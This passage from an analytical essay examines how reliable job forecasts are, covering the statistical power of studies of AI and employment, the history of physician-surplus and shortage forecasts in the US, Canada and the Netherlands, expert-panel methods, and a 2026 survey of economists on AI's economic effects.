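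This is consistent with the payroll results. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and took a job in a shop is employed, but not in the exposed occupation.

### What "no effect found" rules out

When economists report no effect, they usually mean that their confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, includes zero. That range may also include large effects. Meng and Chen asked how large an effect the published null results are compatible with.

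Their benchmark is "full conversion", in which employers reduce employment by the full amount of working time that AI saves. In surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers said they spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their hours using generative AI and saved 1.4 to 2.2 per cent, or a little over a third of an hour for each hour of use. Under full conversion, each 1 per cent of working time spent with AI reduces employment by about 0.36 per cent for the dates in their main comparison.

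Meng and Chen then repeated the Budget Lab's comparison using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1 per cent more in the more exposed occupations than in the others, with a confidence interval from 5 per cent less to 8 per cent more. The low end corresponds to a loss of 0.39 per cent for each 1 per cent of time with AI, slightly worse than full conversion.

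So the null result does not rule out full conversion, in which employers have already turned every saved hour into lower employment. By simple proportion, full conversion would have lowered relative employment in these occupations by about 4.5 per cent. The interval includes both that figure and zero, so it is accurate to say that the study found no effect, but the study does not establish that there was none.

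A second comparison, based on earlier work by Chandar, had a wider margin, with a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. The main result was close enough for technical choices to matter. One variant excluded full conversion with 499 simulations, but no longer did once Meng and Chen increased the number to almost two million.

The calculation makes two strong assumptions, that people's time with AI is proportional to their occupation's observed exposure and that employment responds the same way everywhere. Meng and Chen also made several choices after seeing the results. If displaced workers found jobs in less exposed occupations, the comparison would count them twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

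If the comparison is sound, the null results show that exposed occupations as a whole had not lost more than about 5 per cent of their employment relative to others by early 2026. That is strong evidence that mass displacement had not already happened, but weak evidence about what will happen when people use AI for much more than 6 per cent of their working hours.

### What size of effect the data could detect

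A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Economists usually want 80 per cent power, which requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary by chance.

The ADP data cover millions of people but could still miss a small job loss, because the comparison is between about 650 occupations, and employment in each rises and falls for its own reasons. For workers aged 35 to 40, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations is almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The finding that experienced workers have no comparable gap therefore does not rule out a loss several times smaller than the one among young workers.

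*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example. It compared employment growth in 24 European countries with an index of AI hiring. Employment growth was about half a percentage point lower where the index was one standard deviation higher, but most of the information came from two or three countries. The smallest effect the study could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times its estimate, so a null result would have been very weak evidence of no effect.

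Meng and Chen's most detailed comparison uses the BLS's survey of employment in 686 occupations. From May 2022 to May 2025, occupations one standard deviation more exposed grew about 0.7 per cent less, with a standard error of about 0.8. Their figures imply the following:

| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | Relative fall in employment |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.7% |
| Expected under full conversion | 1.2–1.4% |
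| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 2.1% |

The survey could therefore reliably detect an effect only if it was about one and a half times as large as the effect of full conversion. An effect that large could occur if employers cut more jobs than the reported time savings justified, perhaps because they expected AI to improve.

Any effect should become easier to detect as people use AI more. The BLS combines three years of survey rounds in each estimate, and two of the six rounds behind the May 2025 figures took place before the first AI use that Meng and Chen count. The May 2026 figures, which should appear in 2027, will replace those two with rounds from when AI use was much heavier. By a rough calculation from the reported hours, full conversion would then mean a fall of 2.0 to 2.5 per cent, about the smallest effect the survey can detect.

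That date is optimistic. If employers turned only half of the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by 1.0 to 1.25 per cent, and the 2026 figures would probably not reveal it. Detecting an effect half as large usually takes about four times as much data. Waiting for more data also gives other influences on employment more time to accumulate, which makes the estimate less precise. Meng and Chen publish projections of the detectable effect but decline to predict when there will be enough data to answer the question.

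Even with more employment data, researchers would still have to guess how much each occupation uses AI. Meng and Chen want the organisations that track AI and jobs to publish the hours people spend using AI in each occupation, alongside the employment figures. Researchers could then check whether employment had fallen most where people used AI most, without relying on exposure scores as a proxy.

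## How people and governments respond to a forecast

Even a forecast built on good data can fail, because people may act on it before the target year. If planners announce a surplus of doctors, governments may fund fewer school places and students may choose other careers, so the surplus never appears. Such a forecast is self-defeating. The opposite is a self-fulfilling forecast, as when people hear that a bank will fail, withdraw their money and cause the failure. The AAMC accepts that projections of doctor numbers can change the behaviour of students and policymakers.

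### The training-delay cycle

Doctors take so long to train that a government responding to a shortage today changes the supply only years later. Because of this delay, even sensible decisions can lead to a cycle of shortages and surpluses.

Suppose a country always needs 100,000 doctors and loses 3,000 a year. It has 90,000 and has been training just enough to replace those who leave. Every ten years its planners set the yearly number of new students at 3,000, plus a tenth of any current shortage or minus a tenth of any current surplus. Training takes ten years, so the students who enter in one decade start work in the next.

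| Year | Doctors | Balance | New students a year | New doctors a year over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,000 | Shortage of 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 90,000 | Shortage of 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 | None | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 30 | 110,000 | Surplus of 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 40 | 110,000 | Surplus of 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | None | 3,000 | 2,000 |
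| 60 | 90,000 | Shortage of 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The cycle then starts again, although the requirement never changed. The planners go wrong in year 10, when the country is still 10,000 doctors short but already has enough students in training to close the gap. If the planners had counted those students, they would have gone back to 3,000 places and supply would have settled at 100,000.

*Ten years of health workforce planning in the Netherlands* (Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden, 2012) says that health care in many countries constantly alternates between shortage and oversupply. Economists call this a pork cycle, after a similar pattern in pig farming.

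### Forecasts that stay true

Counting the students in training does not help if the forecast itself changes how many people apply. Suppose that a country will have 6,000 surplus doctors if its planners publish nothing, but that one student chooses another career for every two surplus doctors they announce. Then

*actual surplus = 6,000 − 0.5 × announced surplus*

If the planners announce a surplus of 6,000, the surplus will be 3,000. If they announce 3,000, it will be 4,500. But if they announce 4,000, it will be 4,000, so the forecast is still true after people act on it.

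Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and a model performatively stable if it remains the best fit to the data that result from using it. They showed that repeatedly refitting a model to new data leads to a stable one if, among other conditions, people respond weakly enough to its predictions.

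Similarly, if planners in the doctor example replace each forecast with the latest result, the forecast surplus goes from 6,000 to 3,000, 4,500 and 3,750, and gradually approaches 4,000. If three students left for every two surplus doctors announced, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. An announced surplus of 6,000 would produce a shortage of 3,000, and announcing that shortage would produce a surplus of 10,500.

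The stable forecast is accurate, but it still leaves a surplus of 4,000 doctors. A government that wanted no surplus would do better to announce 12,000, a false forecast that would balance supply with requirement.

### The American cap on residencies

In March 1997 the American Medical Association and other physicians' groups said in a joint statement that "the United States is on the verge of a serious oversupply of physicians". The association suggested cutting the number of residency positions from 25,000 to fewer than 19,000, according to an opinion article in Undark (2019). Later that year Congress passed the Balanced Budget Act, which capped the number of Medicare-supported residents at roughly the 1996 level. Hospitals could still train more, but without extra money from Medicare.

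The forecasts were one reason for the cap. Another was that Congress wanted to balance the federal budget by 2002, and the cap was one of several ways to save money on Medicare. A lecture from Columbia University lists both motives. Cooper made a stronger claim in *Unraveling the Physician Supply Dilemma* (2013), writing that the surplus forecasts "fueled" the legislation. Congress might have capped the funding anyway, but the cap would have been harder to defend if the profession had been warning of a shortage.

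Growth in residency training stopped for a while. *US residency training before and after the 1997 Balanced Budget Act* (2008) reports 98,143 residents and fellows in 1997 and 98,258 in 2002. The number rose to 106,012 by 2007, even though the cap still applied. Part of that increase came from American graduates choosing specialties with longer training, which raises the number of residents without adding as many new doctors.

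Cooper claimed in 2013 that the country would have had no shortage if residencies had kept growing at their earlier rate. This is hard to test, because nobody knows whether hospitals would have kept adding residencies without the cap. The recovery after 2002 suggests that the cap slowed the growth of training but did not stop it.

The AAMC had endorsed limits on residency funding but later called for medical schools to enrol 30 per cent more students than in 2002, Inside Higher Ed reported. Cooper expected more than 27,000 new American medical graduates in 2020, 50 per cent more than in 2000. Schools were expanding in response to a forecast shortage, but their graduates needed residencies before they could practise, and Medicare's residency funding still reflected a forecast surplus. The cap on that funding remains in force, according to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet*. The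 association supports a bill to fund 14,000 more positions over seven years.

### Why feedback does not explain the missing surplus

The cap came too late to prevent the surplus that GMENAC had forecast for 2000. A doctor who began a three-year residency in 1998 would not have finished until 2001.

Earlier responses to GMENAC's forecast cannot explain why the predicted surplus of doctors did not appear, because supply in 2000 was slightly higher than GMENAC had projected. Supply might have been higher still without the warnings, but the country had far more doctors than GMENAC thought it would require, and they found work.

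If doctors create extra work for themselves, they would be responding to the number of other doctors competing for patients. That number would be the same without a forecast, so the extra work does not count as feedback from the forecast.

Responses to the surplus forecasts may have contributed to later shortages, because people who would otherwise have started residencies around 2000 would have been practicing for most of the following decades.

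### Canada's cuts and reversal

Canada acted on its fear of a surplus more directly. The number of practising doctors had grown by 108 per cent since universal insurance arrived in the 1960s, while the population had grown by only 31 per cent. In 1990, facing recession and heavy public debt, deputy health ministers commissioned a report from the economists Morris Barer and Greg Stoddart. Health ministers met in January 1992 to consider it and agreed to cut medical school entry by 10 per cent, cut postgraduate training places by 10 per cent and recruit fewer foreign graduates for training. Marchildon and Di Matteo note in *Physician workforce planning and the health spending cycle* that governments made these cuts but carried out few of the other reforms they had agreed to, such as changing how doctors were paid.

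By the late 1990s doctors' organisations were complaining of a shortage. Chan (2002), in *From Perceived Surplus to Perceived Shortage*, investigated what had happened. Between 1990 and 1993, 1,040 more doctors entered practice each year than left it. Between 1994 and 2000 the yearly difference was only 313, which left Canada with about 5,100 fewer doctors than if the earlier rate had continued. Chan divided this decline among its causes:

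| Cause | Share of the decline |
|---|---|
| Longer postgraduate training | 25% |
| Fewer foreign-trained doctors | 22% |
| End of a temporary surge in new doctors | 21% |
| More retirements | 17% |
| Smaller medical school classes from the 1980s | 9% |
| Migration and other losses | 3% |
| The 10 per cent cut agreed in 1992 | 2% |

The cut in medical school enrollment accounted for only about 100 of the missing doctors by 2000. Chan expected most of its effect to come later, because the first smaller class graduated in 1997 and then needed at least two more years of training. A larger cause was the unintended effect of a 1993 change to training rules. Canada abolished an internship that had let doctors enter general practice after one year, and required a two-year residency instead.

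Policies meant to limit the number of doctors can explain about a third of the decline, if they caused the whole fall in foreign-trained doctors. The share is somewhat larger if retirement incentives also had an effect. Chan warns that data of this kind cannot prove which policy caused which change.

Chan found that the number of doctors per person, adjusted for an ageing population and for changes in the age and sex of doctors, had fallen 5.1 per cent from its 1993 peak. That returned it to the level of 1987, when governments were worried about a surplus. One of Chan's explanations is that doctors and patients had become used to the level of care available in 1993. The economy had also recovered, and governments faced pressure to spend more on health.

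The governments that had made the cuts then reversed them. *Cost cuts haunt medical body* (Times Higher Education, January 2001) reported 107 extra places for first-year medical students. New students needed at least six years to become doctors, and the number of doctors per 100,000 people stayed between 184 and 191 until 2006. It then rose to more than 240 by the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Marchildon and Di Matteo, this growth revived the fear of a surplus, and governments cut funding for residencies again.

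### Emergency medicine applicants

The 2021 forecast of 7,845 surplus emergency doctors offers a more recent test, because the United States publishes detailed figures on who applies for residencies. Each spring a national matching system assigns medical graduates to residency posts. These are the results for emergency medicine, from *Five-Year Trends in Emergency Medicine Match Results and Future Outlook*:

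| Year | Posts | Applicants | Posts unfilled in the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,665 | 3,323 | 13 |
| 2021 | 2,840 | 3,734 | 14 |
| 2022 | 2,921 | 3,081 | 219 |
| 2023 | 3,010 | 2,765 | 554 |
| 2024 | 3,026 | 3,574 | 135 |
| 2025 | 3,068 | 3,753 | 65 |

The 2021 applicants had applied before the forecast appeared. Over the next two years, the number of applicants fell by 26 per cent, as expected if the forecast was self-defeating.

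But the pandemic happened at almost the same time. *The 2022 and 2023 Emergency Medicine Residency Match* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2023) suggests that early praise for "healthcare heroes" may have attracted students in 2021, before burnout and strained emergency departments put them off. That would make 2021 a misleading base year. The fall is only 17 per cent when measured from 2020.

Hospitals had also kept adding posts. If they had offered only as many posts in 2023 as in 2020, and the same number of applicants had matched, 209 posts would have been empty instead of 554.

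For *Push and Pull* (2025), Kiemeney, Morris and colleagues surveyed 213 people in 2023, most of whom had applied to emergency medicine. When asked why so many posts had gone unfilled, 53 per cent of those who answered named job security or the future workforce, and 19 per cent named COVID-19. These answers are mostly guesses about other people, because the sample included few students who had decided against the specialty. When respondents rated the influences on their own decision, the forecast was less of a deterrent than corporate control, crowding or burnout.

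The later recovery does not show whether the forecast or the pandemic had deterred students, because by then the pandemic had eased and researchers had begun to doubt the forecast. However, graduates of MD-granting American schools filled only 1,377 posts in 2025, down from 1,765 in 2021, and the pandemic could no longer easily explain the difference. The forecast probably deterred some students, but nobody has measured how many.

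The number of doctors training in emergency medicine did not fall. The matching system has a second round for leftover posts, which filled all but 44 of them in 2023 (Pelletier‐Bui, Hopson and colleagues, 2024, *Cracking the code on the emergency medicine match*). About 2,950 people therefore got posts that year, more than the 2,826 who had matched in 2021. Many of the replacements came from osteopathic schools, which award a separate American medical degree, or from medical schools abroad. In 2026 hospitals offered 3,198 posts and filled 3,058 in the main round, according to NRMP (2026), which runs the match. AAEM's *Joint Match Statement 2026* (2026) calls this the largest group ever to match into the specialty.

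The forecast may have changed who trained as an emergency doctor without much changing how many did. If there is no surplus in 2030, a drop in the number of trainees will not be the reason.

Anaesthesiology shows that a forecast can change the supply of doctors it predicts. The number of graduates in the specialty quadrupled between 1984 and 1993, and in 1994 researchers predicted an oversupply. The prediction was widely publicised, and in 1995 the match filled as few as 44 per cent of posts. Pelletier‐Bui and colleagues report that applications began to recover only after 2001, when new data indicated a large shortage. Even in 2011, fewer doctors entered the specialty than in 1993. There was no pandemic this time, but the forecast was not the only influence, because new anaesthesiologists were already struggling to find jobs.

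### How the Dutch revise their forecasts

In the Netherlands, the response to a forecast is part of the planning process. In 1999 doctors, training institutions and health insurers founded an advisory body, the Capaciteitsorgaan, which recommends how many people should start each kind of medical training. Its planners project supply and requirement 10 to 20 years ahead, then calculate how many trainees would make the two equal. Van Greuningen and colleagues explain that the planners do not assume supply matched requirement in the base year. In 2009, for example, the country's general practitioners (GPs) supplied 7,290 full-time equivalents, and experts judged that patients needed 1 per cent more.

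The planners usually repeat the exercise every three years, so they can correct a mistake before a whole generation of doctors has trained. *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections* (Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden, 2013) estimates how large the mistakes might be by running the current model from past dates and comparing its projections with the actual number of GPs in each year from 1998 to 2011. The table gives the average error, ignoring whether the projection was too high or too low.

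| Years projected ahead | Using 5 years of past data | Using 10 years | Using 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| 15 | 9.0% | 12.4% | 14.9% |

There were 8,801 GPs on average over the period, so these errors range from 167 to 1,311 doctors. Most projections were too low. Using more past data made the projections worse, because GPs had begun to retire later than they did in the older data. The researchers had expected more data to help. In practice the planners used 15 years of data to project 10 or 15 years ahead, and those combinations had average errors of 9.1 and 14.9 per cent respectively.

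Five-year projections were much more accurate, but planning only five years ahead would leave little time to correct an imbalance. The number of training places would have to swing sharply from year to year. As a compromise, planners can keep projecting far ahead but replace old assumptions often.

The planners' advice had influenced how many trainees started, so the backtest used the actual number. It therefore tests the supply calculation without that feedback, but not whether the planners asked for the right number of trainees, which depends on how many GPs are needed. In 2012 Van Greuningen and colleagues thought it plausible that planning had kept GP supply and demand in balance, but the country now has a shortage.

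The government also cannot make doctors take the training places it funds. In May 2026 the care minister accepted advice to fund 1,028 places for new GPs, in a letter published in the Tweede Kamer's *Arbeidsmarktbeleid en opleidingen zorgsector* (2026). The minister acknowledged in the letter that doctors were not filling all the places for GPs and others who work outside hospitals. The latest projections account for unfilled places for the first time, but they leave out the effect of new technology. The planners expect that technology may change how many professionals are needed, but they cannot yet estimate the effect.

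### Responses to AI job forecasts

Forecasts of AI displacement could set off similar responses among students, employers, professions and governments. Some of these responses would make the forecasts wrong, and others would help them come true.

American residency programmes ignored Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. If they had followed it, the country would have fewer radiologists, and people might have taken the decline as evidence that AI was displacing workers.

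Students may now be avoiding programming or accounting because of AI, as some probably avoided emergency medicine. Falling enrolment alone would not prove this, since students also respond to current pay and vacancies. The effect on a forecast's accuracy would depend on what it predicted. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 new graduates and 80 jobs in an occupation, and 30 of those students choose another subject as a result. The remaining 70 all find work, and employers have 10 vacancies. The forecast of unemployed graduates was wrong, but only 70 people are employed instead of the 80 the forecaster expected.

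Such choices also take time to affect the labor market. Most American students who start a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, around the end of the five-year period covered by Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs.

Employers can respond much faster. If they stop hiring junior staff because they expect AI to do the work, the forecast job losses happen before AI has replaced anyone. That this is happening on a large scale is still conjecture. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring of young people fell in exposed occupations, but did not show that employers were acting in anticipation. The Danish finding that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use is consistent with anticipation, but also with causes unrelated to AI. The most direct evidence, an experiment cited by Frank and colleagues, suggests that employers are not acting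 in anticipation, because learning what AI could do did not lead them to cut their hiring plans.

If employers cut junior hiring because they expect AI to displace workers, the forecast could come true for juniors but help create a shortage of senior staff years later, because juniors take time to train. Suppose a firm needs 100 senior engineers, loses five a year and replaces them with juniors it hired five years earlier. It hires no juniors from 2026 to 2028 because it expects AI to do senior work by 2031. If AI can't, the firm will be 15 senior engineers short by the end of 2033.

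Forecasts may also speed up adoption. A firm that buys AI because it expects its competitors to do so helps make a forecast of rapid adoption come true, but it may still keep its staff.

Professions that fear displacement may try to restrict their substitutes. After the forecast of a surplus of emergency physicians, for example, the American College of Emergency Physicians worked to ensure that doctors adequately supervised nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Doctors could demand similar rules for AI, which would make a displacement forecast less likely to come true. Medicare's requirement that a physician make the final reading of a scan already has this effect, but lawmakers may not have adopted or kept it because of such forecasts.

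Governments could also make a forecast fail by slowing the development of AI or its use at work. Economists and AI researchers called for a political response in their July 2026 statement, but the effect of any law to slow AI is still conjecture. An effective law might only delay displacement, but that would be enough to make a forecast with a fixed date wrong.

If mass displacement does not arrive when forecast, forecasters may say that their warnings prevented it. That would be believable only if people and governments had responded early enough and on a large enough scale, which they did not do after forecasts of a surplus of American doctors. If a law to slow AI had prevented displacement, firms would be using less AI than forecast. If firms were using as much AI as forecast and still employing the same number of people, the forecasters would have been wrong about how many workers firms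 would need.

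## Expert judgement and its blind spots

Nobody has data on how much work people will want done in ten years, so forecasters often ask experts. GMENAC did this in the late 1970s with 16 specialty panels and 210 consultants. Jacoby, who directed the government office that staffed the committee, describes the effort in *Physician Manpower* (1981).

### How the panels reached their numbers

The panels used a modified form of the Delphi method. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the original method in the 1950s for questions on which no quantitative data existed, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. In a standard Delphi exercise, experts submit estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for an eminent member to sway the rest.

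GMENAC's panels took their starting figures from a government survey of Americans' illnesses. They estimated the numbers of patients and visits, as in the migraine example, and how many of those visits a nurse or other clinician could handle. The general internal medicine panel did this for about 400 disease categories. Most panellists were doctors, but the obstetrics panel included a nurse-midwife and a consumer. Jacoby describes the aim as consensus "in the absence of empirical evidence".

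Averaging many opinions reduces the errors that vary from person to person, but not the errors everyone shares. Suppose 13 panellists estimate the length of a visit that will take 30 minutes. Each has a personal error of about 10 minutes, too high or too low, and all of them also guess 8 minutes too low because they are picturing today's patients. Averaging shrinks the personal errors to about 3 minutes (10 ÷ √13), but the shared error remains 8 minutes. Further rounds of estimates bring the panellists closer to each other, which makes the result look more certain even if it is no closer to 30 minutes.

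A different procedure could also give a very different answer. Using published studies, GMENAC first roughly estimated that the country would need 5,500 neurologists in 1990, which implied a surplus of 3,150. A panel later worked through the specialty disease by disease and raised the requirement to 8,350, which reduced the surplus to 300.

### From a standard of care to a forecast

GMENAC's staff considered projecting demand instead of need, but thought this would carry the faults of the existing health system into the future. They expected an estimate of need to be too high, if anything, because people don't seek care for every illness. They therefore left out conditions that clear up without treatment and those for which people rarely see a doctor. GMENAC tentatively accepted the result as a desirable target.

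Such a target is reasonable for planners to have. *A work force model to support the adoption of best practice care* argues that the market for health workers functions badly, so planners who rely on demand are unlikely to get an efficient or fair result. But GMENAC subtracted its target from the projected supply and announced that the country was heading for a surplus. The calculation showed that there would be more doctors than patients ought to need, which people could easily take to mean more than patients would use.

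GMENAC recognized that the need for psychiatrists could exceed the demand for them. It estimated that the country needed 38,500 general psychiatrists, 8,000 more than the projected supply, but doubted that so many could find work, because patients gave psychiatric care low priority and insurance paid for too little of it. It did not apply the same reasoning to cardiologists, whose projected supply was nearly twice the estimated need but who could still find plenty of work if demand exceeded need.

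Before GMENAC had any results, OTA wrote that if the federal forecast of demand turned out much higher than GMENAC's estimate of need, powerful forces were probably pushing the use of doctors beyond what good care required. GMENAC's estimate for 1990 was 19 per cent below the federal forecast. On OTA's reading, this gap was a reason to expect that doctors would be busy and to ask whether all their work was necessary.

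Actual practice varied so much that almost any standard would have matched it somewhere. Jacoby reports a comparison with surgery rates in ten areas of Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont. At the lowest rates, the whole country would have needed about 18,000 surgeons in seven specialties in 1990. At the highest rates, it would have needed 38,000. GMENAC's figure was 30,000.

GMENAC allowed for some of this uncertainty by treating a specialty as near balance if its supply was between 80 and 120 per cent of the requirement. The projected national supply for 1990 was 115 per cent of the requirement, so the surplus of 70,000 doctors would also count as near balance by that rule. If the panels did not share the same errors, those errors would partly cancel out across specialties, and the national total would deserve a narrower margin. The projection for 2000, at 129 per cent, was outside even the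 80 to 120 per cent range.

### Salsberg's diagnosis

In 2007 Edward Salsberg, the workforce researcher who had objected to national forecasts based on HMOs, listed the circumstances in which physician forecasts had gone wrong:

- Forecasters used rates of care based on need.
- They assumed that the health system would be reformed.
- They worked from a vision of how care should look.
- They used the number of doctors to try to force change.

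GMENAC is the obvious example of the first, and Weiner's HMO forecast is the obvious example of the second. COGME's preference for generalists in the 1990s fits the third, although Green and colleagues found that earlier workforce reports included little about what a primary care doctor would do. Canada's governments came close to the fourth when they cut medical school places to limit health spending. Jacoby thought workforce policy mostly reacted to symptoms of how insurers paid for care. GMENAC considered payment the major issue, but its main advice was to train and admit fewer doctors.

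In each case, the forecaster predicted the future they preferred rather than the likely one. This explains the surplus forecasts well, but not every error. The Israeli researchers who underestimated how many anaesthesiologists would be needed had no reform in mind and mostly assumed that things would stay the same.

Forecasters also tend to model one profession at a time. *A synthesis of recent analyses of human resources for health requirements* reviewed projections from rich countries and found that most methods could not account for one profession substituting for another. Most national projections for doctors and nurses showed shortages, while several for pharmacists and dentists showed large surpluses. Green and colleagues noted that by 2004, American primary care had nearly as many nurse practitioners and physician assistants as family doctors.

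This habit usually makes estimates of how many doctors are needed too high, because it leaves out other people who could do the work. OTA also warned that separate specialty panels might inflate these estimates by counting the same patient's care twice. The habit cannot explain why the predicted surpluses never appeared, since those forecasts had put the need too low, but it is a better reason to doubt forecasts of shortages.

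### Why agreement misled

GMENAC forecast a surplus of 145,000 doctors for 2000, and Weiner forecast one of 165,000. GMENAC had added up the care each disease would require, while Weiner had applied HMO staffing levels to the wider population, so the second forecast looked like independent confirmation of the first. COGME and the Institute of Medicine also warned of too many doctors or specialists.

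The forecasts of the 1990s were less independent than they looked, because they relied on the same assumption that managed care would keep spreading and would need fewer specialists. GMENAC reported before managed care spread widely, but its standard was also based on less care than Americans were using. Neither GMENAC nor Weiner allowed enough for people wanting more care as they grew richer.

Statisticians have a formula for how much agreement is worth. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *r*, they contain as much information as this many independent ones:

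*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Four forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2 independent forecasts. Nobody has measured the correlation for the forecasts of a physician surplus, but a fifth forecast that also assumed the spread of managed care would have added little. The BLS's forecasts were more useful because they started from economic trends and so could be wrong for different reasons.

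### Whether the forecasters' interests mattered

Many of the people who made or promoted these forecasts had something to gain. Practising doctors benefit from having fewer competitors, and governments and insurers that believe doctors create demand for their own services hope to save money by having fewer of them. Medical schools and teaching hospitals, by contrast, gain students and funding when there is a shortage. Groups that favoured expansion embraced the 1960s figure of a shortage of 50,000 doctors, and Ginzberg and colleagues remarked that such numbers were "relatively easy to manufacture" and spread quickly in a friendly environment.

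COGME, a federal advisory body, and the AAMC, an interested association representing medical schools and teaching hospitals, also drew on the same expert. Salsberg was working at the AAMC when *The US Physician Workforce* (Salsberg and Forte, 2004) presented the methods and findings of COGME's forthcoming report, which projected a shortage.

But forecasters' interests are a poor guide to their forecasts. GMENAC's panels found surpluses in most surgical specialties, which would suit surgeons who wanted less competition. Yet in Ontario the need-based method gave the highest of the three estimates for eye specialists. The AAMC endorsed limits on residency funding in the 1990s, although its own members received that money. Although HRSA has no medical schools to fill, it projects a larger shortage than the AAMC's latest estimate.

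Interests may have had more influence on what people did with the numbers than on the numbers themselves. Green and colleagues, who worked for the family doctors' academy, projected about 151,000 family doctors in 2020, against a need for 95,600 under a new model of practice. They said this did not necessarily mean the country should train fewer, and that an excess might be "a critical national asset". An organisation with no stake in family medicine might have drawn a different conclusion. This evidence is circumstantial, and none of it shows that a forecaster changed a number to suit an employer.

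Forecasts about AI raise similar suspicions of self-interest. A company that sells AI may gain if investors believe its product can replace expensive staff, but its leaders' warnings of job losses also invite regulation. As with the physician forecasts, we cannot judge whether a forecast is right by who benefits from it.

### What economists and AI experts expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters what AI would do to the American economy. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago led the survey, which ran between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked for AI companies and the rest in policy research. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mainly on geopolitics. The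 survey took respondents eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the experts invited completed it.

Respondents forecast the economy as they expected it to be, and then again under three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
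- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents.

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 and the rapid one 14.0. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving the slow scenario 45.0 per cent and the rapid one 12.6.

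The table gives each group's median forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was 62.6 per cent in January 2025.

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
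| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

The median economist expected labour force participation in 2050 to be 59.2 per cent with slow AI progress and 55.0 per cent with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues translate the difference into about 10 million lost jobs. Economists expected unemployment of 6 per cent in the rapid scenario, far below the 10–20 per cent in Dario Amodei's warning. Their forecasts of lower participation and 6 per cent unemployment are compatible because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

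These medians leave out a great deal of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress. With the most extreme tenth at each end excluded, the combined forecasts for participation ranged from about 45 to 65 per cent. At the low end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

Economists also predicted which occupations would grow by 2030. Their answers were unrelated to the 2023 exposure scores, so they either distrusted the scores or thought other factors affected employment more.

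The survey avoided GMENAC's main mistake by asking respondents separately what they expected to happen and what they wanted. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation more than any of the other five policies, but only 13.7 per cent supported it.

Shared assumptions are harder to avoid. All three groups forecast GDP growth of 2.5 per cent up to 2030, but their agreement may be less reassuring than it seems. The survey's website displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept the forecasts too close to history.

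### How much of the disagreement is about AI

Some researchers think that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says the huge range of growth forecasts exists largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence and most economists do not. Tom Cunningham of METR made a similar argument in 2025.

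Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variation in the economists' forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variation | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
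| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Almost all the disagreement among economists was about AI's economic effects rather than the likelihood of rapid progress. The middle half of economists put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7 and 20 per cent. Moving that difference of 13.3 percentage points from the slow scenario, with median growth of 2.0 per cent, to the rapid one, with 3.3 per cent, raises expected growth by only roughly 0.17 points. But when economists all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

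The result depends on economists expecting even rapid AI progress to have fairly modest effects. In an example from Karger and colleagues, two imaginary forecasters expect growth of 6 or 8 per cent with rapid progress and about 2 per cent without it, and the difference between scenarios accounts for 89 per cent of the variation. Cunningham could therefore be right about the dispute between typical economists and people who expect explosive growth, few of whom seem to have been in the sample.

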